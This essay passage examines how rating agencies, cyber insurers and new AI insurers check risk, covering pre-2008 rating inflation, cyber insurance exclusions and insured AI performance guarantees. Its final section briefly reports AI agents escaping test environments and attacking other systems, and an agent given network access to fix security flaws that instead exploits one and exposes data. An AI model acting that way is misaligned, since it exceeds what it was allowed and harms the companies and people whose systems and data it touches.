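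Each of those 12 banks brought, on average, nearly 7% of the subprime deals. But Moody's records of corporate debt cover more than 11,000 companies and other borrowers, and Moody's could offend almost any one of them without a noticeable loss of revenue. This may be why the same payment arrangement did less damage in the corporate bond market.

CDO issuance also grew quickly, from $157 billion worldwide in 2004 to $552 billion in 2006, and the agencies charged up to $750,000 to rate a CDO. Efing and Hau cite research finding that structured securities had become the agencies' most important source of income.

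### Why reputation did not stop it

The agencies often argued that they would not risk their reputations for a fee. That might be true if investors were likely enough to discover lenient ratings. Suppose leniency brings an agency an extra $100 million a year, but the agency would lose $1 billion in future profits if investors discovered it. If the chance of discovery is one in five each year, the expected loss is $200 million, and the agency earns more by being strict. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is only $50 million, and the agency earns more by being lenient.

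A housing boom makes lenient ratings less likely to be discovered. When prices are rising, a borrower who cannot make the payments can usually sell the house or refinance the loan, so even bad mortgages seldom cause losses. Agencies also earn the most in fees at these times, because arrangers are issuing so many securities. Economic models by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, among others, predict that agencies will be most lenient in a boom.

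Being caught may also hurt an agency less than the agencies suggested. If all three make the same mistake, investors angry with one have no obviously better agency to turn to. A poor record on mortgages need not hurt an agency's business in corporate bonds, where its record is good. Some investors don't check ratings carefully, and others benefit from a generous rating because it lets them satisfy a regulator.

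An agency also has a reputation among arrangers. Efing and Hau cite a model by Sivan Frenkel of a market where the same few issuers keep returning to the same agencies. In such a market, an agency may worry more about being known as difficult than as lenient.

This means that one cannot assume reputation kept the agencies honest. It does not prove that they were lenient, because an agency's managers could care about accuracy for its own sake or expect a crash sooner than everyone else.

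### The downgrades

Moody's downgraded structured securities 986 times in 2006 and 8,109 times in 2007, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. It downgraded them 36,880 times in the first nine months of 2008, and 11,327 of those downgrades were of securities rated AAA. The average downgrade was 2.5 notches in 2006, 4.7 in 2007 and 5.8 in 2008. The average for corporate bonds had stayed below two notches even in a recession.

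*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that more than 90% of the AAA ratings that the agencies gave to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk, the range of grades for risky bonds. The downgrades included all 75 AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by loans from Long Beach, a subprime lender.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that Moody's downgraded only about 7% of structured securities in each of 2007 and 2008, which sounds much less alarming. The two figures are compatible because theirs covers all structured securities, including older ones and those backed by other kinds of debt, and their data stop in September 2008. The failure was concentrated in recent securities backed by housing. Of the securities that eventually fell eight notches or more, 86% were issued between 2006 and 2008.

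By February 2009, financial institutions worldwide had written off $520 billion, about $218 billion of it from CDOs built out of other securities.

The size of the downgrades shows that many ratings were badly wrong, but not whether the agencies were biased or just mistaken. An honest agency with a bad model could have had to make downgrades just as large.

### What investigators found

Lori Richards, who ran the SEC's 2008 examinations of the three agencies, said in an SEC press release that the staff had found shortcomings in each firm's rating process and that all three firms had agreed to broad reforms. According to the same release, the problems were "being fixed in real time".

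The SEC was not a disinterested judge of how the problems had arisen, because its own oversight was also blamed. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005, later explained to the Senate why the agencies had failed. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) lists the SEC's failure to oversee the agencies properly as the first reason.

The Senate subcommittee's own inquiry lasted two years, and it could subpoena documents. It found internal emails showing that agency staff knew their ratings would not "hold", and others describing delays to tougher criteria to "massage the … numbers to preserve market share". When the agencies updated their models to reflect riskier mortgages, they often failed to apply the new versions to securities they had already rated. They also helped banks rush deals to market before stricter criteria took effect.

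The US Justice Department later sued S&P, and Efing and Hau quote a 2004 memorandum from its complaint. Under the memorandum, staff discussing rating criteria were to seek "client information and feedback" from "Client Value Managers", the employees responsible for S&P's commercial relationships with its clients. It is odd to get this feedback through employees whose job is to keep clients happy, though an agency could have innocent reasons to ask clients how its criteria work in practice.

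In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the subcommittee blamed fees, but also poor models, too few staff, pressure from investment banks, and regulations that encouraged investors to seek top grades. Emails are good evidence that some employees felt commercial pressure. But investigators naturally pick out the worst ones, and it is hard to tell from them how many ratings changed as a result. Statistical studies can help with that.

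### Evidence from the ratings

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of rating shopping in 30,499 securities held by the 534 CDOs in their sample. If an arranger had hired only the most generous agency, the security should have just one rating, and that rating should be less reliable. So they checked which securities an agency had downgraded by January 2008.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, after adjusting for differences in the kinds of securities and their years. Without that adjustment the pattern was reversed, with agencies having downgraded 13% of the securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Among AAA securities, having one rating instead of two raised the adjusted probability of a downgrade by 13.8 points. The AAA result is uncertain, because the effect became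 smaller and statistically insignificant when they compared the groups in a slightly different way.

S&P had issued about 70% of the ratings on securities rated by only one agency, and those ratings were the most likely to be downgraded, though not among AAA securities. An earlier episode also suggests that arrangers had favoured S&P for its leniency. In December 2005 S&P changed its criteria for CDOs and put layers of 18 deals on its watch list for possible rating changes. No other agency had rated 14 of the 18. Mark Adelson, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, thought this probably reflected rating shopping.

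Still, shopping of this simple kind cannot explain most of the crash, because only about 6% of the securities had a single rating and more than 80% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz call their evidence "suggestive". They add that an arranger might get lenient ratings from two agencies by threatening to use only one.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA layers of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. If issuers had simply shopped for the most favourable rating, the layers with one rating should have defaulted more often. The two agencies often disagreed about how risky the assets were, yet they typically approved AAA layers of exactly the same size. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency tended to adjust its own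 result upwards. This looks like catering, in which agencies relax their standards to win issuers' business, and it suggests that a second rating was worth less than investors thought.

#### Did bigger clients get better ratings?

If rating agencies were afraid of losing business, they should have given their most generous ratings to the clients who brought them the most business. Efing and Hau tested this with 672 deals issued between 1999 and 2011. They converted each agency's ratings of a deal into the extra interest that investors would normally demand on bonds with those ratings, so a lower figure means more generous ratings.

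Big clients might have had safer loans or better managers, so Efing and Hau adjusted for late payments on the loans, the protection built into each deal, and lasting differences between issuers. They could adjust for issuer differences because issuers divided their business between the agencies in different proportions. For example, Bank of America gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave them equal amounts. If agencies favour good customers, S&P should have rated Bank of America's deals more generously than Fitch did, but not Royal Bank of Scotland's.

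They found that agencies favoured issuers that gave them more business. A one-standard-deviation increase in the business an issuer shared with an agency was associated with a 41% fall in the extra interest implied by the ratings, from about 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points on an average deal. On a $1 billion deal, that difference comes to $400,000 a year. The effect appeared at all three agencies. It was stronger for complicated deals and during the boom years of 2004 to 2006, as the reputation models predict.

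A simpler comparison gave a similar result. Moody's rated 33% of the value of the average deal below AAA. For the largest 5% of its clients, the figure was only 25%, even though borrowers in those clients' loan pools were more likely to be behind on their payments.

Some of this could have a more innocent explanation. An issuer might take most of its business to an agency that honestly thinks well of its kind of loan, in which case the generous ratings would have caused the close relationship rather than resulted from it. Even so, the generous agency would earn more than the strict one, which is what critics of issuer payment object to.

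The sample is also mostly European, with only 52 North American deals, whereas the worst losses came from American mortgages. Efing and Hau got a similar result from a much larger sample, but most of those deals lacked some of the data needed to adjust for risk.

#### Adjusting the model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The agency often approved a larger AAA layer than the model supported. In a working version of the paper, they put the average difference at 12.1%.

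These adjustments made ratings less accurate, even though analysts are supposed to use judgment and may know things that a model leaves out. CDOs with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades. The adjustments were also largest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA layer, as though the analysts were trying to bring that layer up to the usual size.

In an earlier study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared the assumptions that two departments at S&P made about the same 355 CDOs, using the same model. The ratings department dealt with the banks and issued the original rating. The surveillance department monitored the CDOs afterwards and had no deals to win. The study used surveillance reports written within 180 days of the rating.

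The surveillance department tended to be more pessimistic than the ratings department. It judged the assets to be at least one notch worse in 37% of cases and at least one notch better in only 10%. It also assumed a stronger tendency for the assets to default together. The further the ratings department's estimate of this tendency fell below the surveillance department's, the worse the later downgrades of the AAA layers were.

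Griffin and Tang found that the later reports were gloomier even before 2007, and even for CDOs that already owned nearly all their assets when S&P rated them. Changes in the market or the assets therefore probably don't explain the gap. Better analysts on the surveillance staff also seem an unlikely explanation, because people in the industry generally believed that the ratings department had better pay and more staff.

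About 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA layer that failed S&P's own test for an AAA rating, according to the surveillance department's figures. S&P had not downgraded those layers by the time of the first surveillance report.

### Could it have been an honest mistake?

The agencies admit that they underestimated how many mortgages would default together. According to Griffin and Tang, the agencies maintain that they based their assumptions on historical data and that fees did not influence them. American house prices had not collapsed nationwide in recent decades, so a model built on data from those decades would have made such a collapse look very unlikely.

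Some of the evidence suggests that the agencies' bad ratings were honest mistakes. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs built from other securities, and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Banks that knew the ratings were worthless would presumably have kept fewer of these securities. The agencies had made a similar mistake before. When the economy slowed in 2001 and 2002, they had to downgrade many CDOs backed by risky corporate bonds, which suggests that their models were generally bad at predicting recessions.

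But not everyone made this mistake. The Senate subcommittee found that Deutsche Bank's top CDO trader called some of the assets in one deal "crap" and "pigs", and that the bank hurried to sell the deal before the market fell. Goldman Sachs bet against mortgage securities while selling them to clients. Some investors may have doubted the ratings too. Efing and Hau cite research by Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan, who found that buyers demanded higher interest on mortgage securities from the largest issuers. That would make sense if buyers suspected the agencies of favouring those issuers.

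An honest forecasting error is a good explanation for the scale of the crash. All three agencies went wrong at once, mostly on the same kind of security, and the biases that researchers have measured seem too small to turn 90% of AAA ratings into junk. If the agency had made the invented pool's $800 million top layer 12.1% too large, the correct size would have been about $714 million. The bias would matter a great deal if the pool lost 25%, because the inflated layer would lose $50 million and the correct one nothing. But in a worse crash, investors would lose heavily even with unbiased ratings. If the pool lost 40%, the correct layer would still lose about 16% of its value, compared with 25% for the inflated one.

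Honest error does not explain why the agencies' mistakes varied with their commercial interests. If bad historical data were the only problem, two departments using the same model should have been equally optimistic, analysts should have adjusted the model's results downwards about as often as upwards, and they should not have waited for a competitor to relax its assumptions before relaxing their own. The emails about market share also weaken the agencies' defence, because people who sincerely trust their criteria have no reason to delay stricter ones.

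The fees may have made the forecasting error last longer. An agency that corrected its model first would have approved smaller AAA layers than its rivals and lost deals to them. Griffin and Tang found almost no gap between the two departments' correlation assumptions in the early years of their sample, but the gap widened from 2005 to 2007, when there was the most money to be made. By July 2007, so many borrowers had fallen behind on their mortgages that the agencies had little choice but to issue mass downgrades. The subcommittee concluded that the downgrades were not an attempt to admit past mistakes.

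## The case that insurers exclude and price instead of checking: cyber insurance

The rating agencies examined mortgage securities and rated them wrongly. An insurer can also fail as a checker by hardly examining its customers at all. It can stay profitable without learning what makes a customer safe, by raising the premium, excluding the risk from cover or hiring good lawyers.

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University think this is roughly what happened in cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, stolen data and similar incidents. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they expect AI insurance to go the same way. They make an exception for dangers that are frequent and easy to see, such as driverless car crashes, because insurers can collect enough data on them to make decent predictions. Schwarcz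 and Kenneth Abraham had already argued in 2022 that insurers are limited as regulators.

Schwarcz and Wolff also conclude that if insurers do little to make customers safer, making AI companies pay more for the harm they cause will not improve safety much either, because the companies will buy insurance. They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and safeguards.

### When checking costs more than it saves

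Underwriters Laboratories could test one heater and learn about every heater of that model. Companies set up their computer networks differently, so an insurer that inspects one customer learns much less about the others.

Suppose a small company pays $4,000 a year for cyber cover, and its insurer expects to pay $3,000 a year in claims. A thorough inspection would cost $5,000 and lead to repairs that halve the expected claims. The insurer would need more than three years to recover the cost, and the customer could move to a rival before then. Raising the premium is much cheaper. An exclusion is also much cheaper, because lawyers write it once and the insurer can add it to thousands of policies.

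Low coverage limits give insurers even less reason to inspect. Trout and colleagues cite a finding that insurance pays only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average data breach. At that rate, a safeguard that prevents $10,000 of expected losses saves the insurer $2,800.

Competition adds to the problem, because a customer choosing between similar policies may prefer the insurer that asks fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers try to avoid upsetting clients by relying on questionnaires instead of more accurate methods. This resembles rating shopping, except that a careless insurer has to pay claims. It therefore has a stronger reason than a rating agency to notice its mistakes, but it can respond to them by charging everyone more.

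### Two decades of cyber insurance

According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, the first significant cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s and offered narrow cover with low limits. Insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost, because companies did not have to report most attacks and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. State laws did require companies to disclose breaches of personal data, so most early policies covered only those breaches.

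Insurers built up their own claims records but were slow to share them, because each hoped that private data would help it set better prices than its rivals. Several large insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021.

Old claims were also a poor guide to new ones, because attackers kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge in claims for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers had not expected the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

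Insurers struggled partly because they did not know how well their customers had protected themselves. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. For example, a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if it had left it off for the accounts with the most access. Trout and colleagues add that customers often answer incorrectly, sometimes on purpose.

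Insurers could not measure security well, so they mostly set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A careful company therefore paid about as much as a careless one of the same size in the same business. But Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers now routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. On a $4,000 premium, the full discount would save $1,000 a year, which might pay for a few simple precautions but not for a security engineer.

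#### Lawyers and ransoms

After an attack on a customer, the insurer usually provides a lawyer, who brings in technical investigators at the insurer's expense. A frank report on what went wrong could help victims sue the customer, so the lawyer may not want the findings written down or shared. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that, as a result, insurers' own claims data do not always show which safeguards the customer had in place.

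Trout, who is much more optimistic about insurers, agrees that this happens and says lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the customer. Trout sees new laws as the only real remedy, because companies that must disclose incidents have less to gain by hiding them. Schwarcz and Wolff think governments could have started requiring reports of cyber incidents twenty years ago, but instead assumed that private companies, led by insurers, would collect the data.

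CSIS summarises a further criticism, from a longer study by Schwarcz and Wolff, that insurers routinely reimbursed ransom payments and so arguably helped to finance the criminals. Extortionists prefer victims who can pay. Fire insurance has no close equivalent apart from arson, since lightning, for example, is no more likely to strike a house whose owner can afford to rebuild.

CSIS accepts most of this and concludes that cyber insurers "priced risk without disciplining it". But in the same report, it argues that underwriters' requirements determined how companies practiced cybersecurity, because Congress passed only narrow laws. Both can be true if insurers strongly influenced which precautions companies claimed to take but seldom checked whether those precautions worked.

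### Scanning and required safeguards

Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently started to overcome their lack of information. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. Trout and colleagues say that an automated scan from outside a company's network takes minutes, and that insurers also get information from their customers' cloud providers. Large companies with complicated risks still get a more detailed examination.

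Cheap scans can make it worthwhile for an insurer to check its customers. Suppose a scan costs $20, and one customer in twenty has a hole in its defences that adds $1,500 to expected claims. The insurer spends $400 on scans for each hole it finds, well below the $1,500 in added claims. Scans can find an outdated server that faces the internet, but they can't show whether an employee would send money to a fraudster posing as the chief executive.

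Cyber insurers have also agreed on some safeguards that customers must have, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for signs of an intruder. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) gives the spread of multi-factor authentication as an example of nervous insurers making a technology safer.

Insurers were slow to require safeguards. Trout and colleagues say that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements sooner, insurers might have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and made the ransomware surge less severe. They blame competition, since an underwriter trying to win customers is in a weak position to make demands. The history gives some support to both sides, because insurers did find useful safeguards and insist on them, but competition slowed them down when the safeguards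 would have done the most good.

Trout also defends crude pricing, arguing that even a premium based only on a company's size and industry rises as the company does more business, which discourages it from expanding a dangerous activity too far. This is reasonable, but such a premium gives the company no reason to carry out the activity more safely.

### What a low loss ratio can show

The main statistical evidence for the optimists comes from loss ratios. Trout and colleagues use figures from 2018 to 2024 for the 20 largest cyber insurance groups, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state regulators. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims surged. Trout and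 colleagues infer that selecting customers carefully and helping them with security lead to fewer and smaller claims.

But an insurer can lower its loss ratio without making anyone safer. For example, an insurer might have 100 customers who pay $10,000 each and together lose $800,000 a year to cyberattacks, all of it covered. The riskier half suffer $600,000 of the losses, and ransomware causes $400,000 of the total.

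| What the insurer does | Premiums | Claims | Loss ratio | Losses suffered by all 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | 80% | $800,000 |
| Doubles its prices | $2,000,000 | $800,000 | 40% | $800,000 |
| Drops the riskier half of its customers | $500,000 | $200,000 | 40% | $800,000 |
| Excludes ransomware | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% | $800,000 |
| Requires safeguards that halve losses | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 40% | $400,000 |

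All four changes halve the loss ratio, but only the required safeguards reduce the damage. In practice the others might also reduce it a little. For instance, a company that loses its cover may improve its security to get it back.

Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences between insurers, and they are probably right. Still, some gap would appear even if every insurer were equally good, because a quarter of 20 groups is only five, and the luckiest five in any year will beat the average. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did well every year. Trout and colleagues do mention two specialists, Corvus and Beazley, that combine cover with extensive security services and report similarly low loss ratios.

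The wider gap in 2020 is weaker evidence than it looks. If claims had risen by 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, every loss ratio would have risen by 40%, and the gap would have grown from 53 points to 74 without any insurer improving relative to the others. Trout and colleagues note that the gap narrowed again once insurers raised their premiums, which shows how strongly prices affect these figures.

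They also cite a survey of German businesses, which is more useful because it measures losses directly. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% among insured companies and about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have caused some of that difference, but companies that buy cyber insurance may already take security more seriously, and insurers turn away some of the worst risks.

A better test would compare similar companies whose insurers demand different safeguards, much as the study of fuel tanks compared two kinds of cover. Required safeguards seem likely to prevent some attacks, but without such a test it is hard to say how many. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

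### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, just as most didn't mention cyberattacks in the 1990s. If a company's chatbot defames somebody, its general liability policy may cover the claim only because nobody thought to exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI.

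Insurers have not examined this exposure closely. According to a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in the London insurance market, "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting" (quoted by CSIS). Yet nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues believed their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

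CSIS cites an estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% from the year before. Riedenstein describes a case in which the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for $110 million, saying that false statements in an AI-generated search summary had cost it $24 million in sales.

#### The standard exclusions

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, the same organisation that grades towns on their fire protection, published standard clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI. They became available for general liability policies in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions of three versions from Verisk, the organisation's parent company:

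- CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that covers products and completed work.

The clauses define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, which covers everything from chatbots to coding agents. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim under the broadest version of the clause.

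Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could invoke it whenever a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, however weak the allegation.

#### How many insurers use them?

By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the standard clauses or their own equivalents (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests.

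An approved exclusion is not necessarily in use. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state records of AI exclusions up to the end of July, 2,369 of them in force, compared with none in mid-2025. The headline about "thousands of CGL policies" seems to rest on this count, but the records are filings with regulators, not policies. An insurer could have filings in force in 40 states without having added the clause to any policy, or could have used one filing for thousands of customers.

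Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed in July, expected that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until customers began renewing their policies. Verisk confirmed the same month that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

The market was still divided in the autumn. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and that the industry had no clear standard. In October, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). By mid-November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and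 errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

#### Could exclusions make AI safer?

The exclusions fit Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction well. Under the standard clauses, a company that tests its chatbot every week loses the same cover as one that has never tested it, so the insurer does not need to find out whether a company tests.

A more hopeful interpretation is that exclusions are the first step towards separate AI policies with proper checks. Cyber insurance developed in roughly that order, though CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years to mature. Some insurers already sell policies that expressly cover AI, but the amounts insured are small compared with what large companies need.

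Exclusions might also encourage caution directly. Trout and colleagues call them a "healthy market correction" that reduces moral hazard. Riedenstein suggests that companies and insurers may respond to the loss of cover by developing stronger safety standards, as happened with multi-factor authentication. But cyber insurers promoted that safeguard by offering cover to companies that used it, whereas an exclusion that applies to every customer gives none of them a reward for being careful.

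A company also has to know about an exclusion before it can respond to it. In October, brokers were still urging businesses to check whether their policies covered AI (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). A business that wrongly believes it is covered may be as careless as an insured one, and its insurer has little reason to check on it because the insurer won't have to pay for the excluded losses.

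## How insured AI performance guarantees work

A company whose ordinary policies exclude AI can look for insurance written specifically for AI. Some of this insurance backs performance guarantees, in which the vendor of an AI system promises that the system will meet a stated measure and owes the customer money if it falls short. The insurer covers that payment. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), has sold this kind of cover since 2018.

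Cyber insurers struggled to find out how well their customers had protected themselves. An AI performance guarantee is easier to check, because it usually concerns one system doing one repetitive job, such as spotting fraud or valuing houses, and the results show whether the system was right.

### From promise to payment

Suppose a vendor wants to sell fraud-detection software to a bank that faces 100,000 cases of fraud a month. To win the sale, the vendor promises to miss at most 2% of the cases and to pay $150 for every miss beyond that. A bad month could cost a small vendor more than it has, so the promise is worth more to the bank if an insurer backs it.

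The insurer first has to decide whether 2% is realistic. Underwriting requires historical data comparing a model's predictions with what happened, according to the Royal Gazette's March 2026 report *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. The vendor in the example might hand over two years of results, and the insurer might also test the detector itself. The insurer then sets a premium and a maximum payment, or refuses to cover the promise.

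The policy includes the 2% threshold, and the parties track performance with data they already collect. Much of this data would come from the bank, which learns of missed frauds when account holders complain. The vendor cannot work out its miss rate without the bank's help, and the insurer depends on both.

One month the detector misses 2.6% of the cases, or 2,600. The vendor had promised no more than 2,000 misses, so it owes the bank $150 for each of the 600 excess cases, or $90,000, which the insurer covers. The bank does not have to prove negligence, because the vendor owes the same amount even if it took every reasonable precaution.

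*Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) describes Munich Re's cover as "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays when a measurement, such as the wind speed at a weather station, passes an agreed level, so nobody has to inspect the damage. Claims can be settled quickly, but the payment may not match the loss. If criminals found a weakness in the detector and used it for 600 thefts of $5,000 each, the bank would lose $3 million but receive only $90,000. Munich Re's *aiSure* page recommends this cover for frequent, small losses that add up.

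The parties also need to choose the measure carefully. If the vendor promises only to limit misses, it could keep that promise by flagging nearly every payment as suspicious, which would infuriate the bank's customers. A sensible contract would therefore limit false alarms too.

A large shortfall is unlikely to be bad luck. If the detector's true miss rate were 2% and misses were independent, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of only about 44 cases, so chance alone would almost never produce 2,600 misses. Something must have changed, perhaps the criminals' methods or the model itself. As Munich Re points out, an AI system repeats a mistake until somebody finds and corrects it, so one bad month is likely to be followed by another. Chance matters more when there are fewer cases. With only 1,000 a month, the same detector would miss 26 or more in about one month out of nine.

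In this example, the insurer sees the vendor's past results and any tests it runs, while the bank may see only the promised threshold and its own results. The bank learns that an insurer studied the evidence and agreed to back the promise, but it doesn't learn the premium. A vendor desperate for a sale could have paid a high premium to insure a reckless promise.

### Munich Re and Mosaic

Munich Re sells its AI cover under the name aiSure. The range began with vendors' guarantees and now also covers lost revenue and business interruption for companies that use AI, as well as legal liabilities such as discrimination or copyright infringement.

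Most of the customers that Munich Re lists use AI for prediction or detection. One, Barker, values luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. Barker promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. If Barker valued a watch at $50,000 and the lender could sell it for only $42,000, Barker would owe $8,000. Other customers predict which web domains criminals will use for attacks, or give early warning of earthquakes.

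In February 2026 Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, began offering AI performance guarantees with Munich Re's help. Mixides reports that the cover goes up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and sells the policies through its cyber specialists, and Munich Re contributes technical expertise and analysis. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance team, said the deal brought that expertise to "the reinsurance side", which suggests that Munich Re also takes on some of the risk.

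Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets a separate threshold for each model, based on what the vendor has promised. Bertram gave three examples:

- A property valuation model might promise to come within 10% of the final sale price.
- A quality-control system might promise to detect 95% of defects.
- A fraud detector might promise to identify at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

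Some of these guarantees take longer to check than others. A factory can find a missed defect the same day by inspecting a sample by hand, but a house may take months to sell. Loans can take years to default, so a lender with a guarantee on a credit model may wait years to learn whether the vendor owes it anything.

### Armilla

Armilla, a Canadian company founded in 2020, began by assessing other companies' AI models. According to *Armilla AI*, a profile by the London insurance market Lloyd's, the company designed a product warranty and a liability policy in the market's start-up programme. It is now a managing general agent, which means it underwrites policies on behalf of insurers who supply the capital. It is also a Lloyd's coverholder, so insurers in that market have authorised it to issue policies for them.

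The warranty, Armilla Guaranteed, works much like the guarantee in the invented example. The vendor and its customer agree on a target for accuracy, bias or some business result, and the warranty pays compensation if the system misses it. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names the insurer Chaucer and the reinsurers Greenlight Re and Swiss Re as backers. Armilla examines the system, and its backers supply the money for claims.

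One customer, MKIII, sells credit unions a model that predicts which borrowers will repay. Armilla says it checked the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and that the warranty pays if accuracy drops below a verified threshold. Munich Re also lists MKIII as a customer and says its cover includes losses from changes in borrowers' behaviour. This matters to a lender because a model trained on loans from good years may do badly in a recession.

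Some of Armilla's other guarantees concern generative AI, where errors are harder to define. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a chatbot for law firms and financial institutions whose vendor guaranteed accurate answers with few hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A fraud detector's miss is obvious once an account holder complains, but someone has to read the chatbot's answers to decide which are false. The parties would need to agree in advance on who will read the answers and how many they will read.

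Vendors buy these warranties largely to win customers. The chief executive of Private AI, which sells software that removes personal details from data, says in a testimonial that Armilla's verification and warranty sped up discussions with large companies. Another Armilla customer, Accend, needed an independent audit to bid for a contract with a large financial technology company.

### How liability policies differ

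Armilla's other product, Armilla Insured, is a liability policy backed by Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. It pays for legal defence, settlements and other people's claims when an AI system causes harm. The insurer usually has to determine whether the customer is legally responsible and how much harm it caused, both of which are settled in advance in a guarantee's contract.

A liability policy also covers harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, a vendor can insure against a lawsuit from someone who says its chatbot defamed them, though it could hardly promise to keep defamation below a set rate.

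The different kinds of cover divide up losses roughly as follows, though the wording of each policy matters.

| What happens | Cover most likely to pay |
|---|---|
| A fraud detector misses more cases than its vendor promised | Performance guarantee |
| A chatbot defames somebody, who sues | AI liability policy |
| Hackers steal customer data from an AI vendor | Cyber policy |
| An AI agent misuses access that its owner gave it and exposes data | Unclear; perhaps a cyber or AI liability policy |

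Insurers were still working out how to handle rogue AI agents in August 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to fix security weaknesses. The agent exploits one instead, moves through the network and exposes private data. Most cyber policies are written for security events such as break-ins, but this case involves no conventional hacker, and the company itself gave the agent access.

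Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, told Reuters that cyber policies will cover some losses caused by agents, but that cases without an attacker are harder. The insurer QBE said its cyber policies still pay if AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their existing policies instead of adding exclusions, though some are discussing exclusions for failures that affect many companies at once. Some insurers may refuse to treat an agent's expensive decision as a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed.

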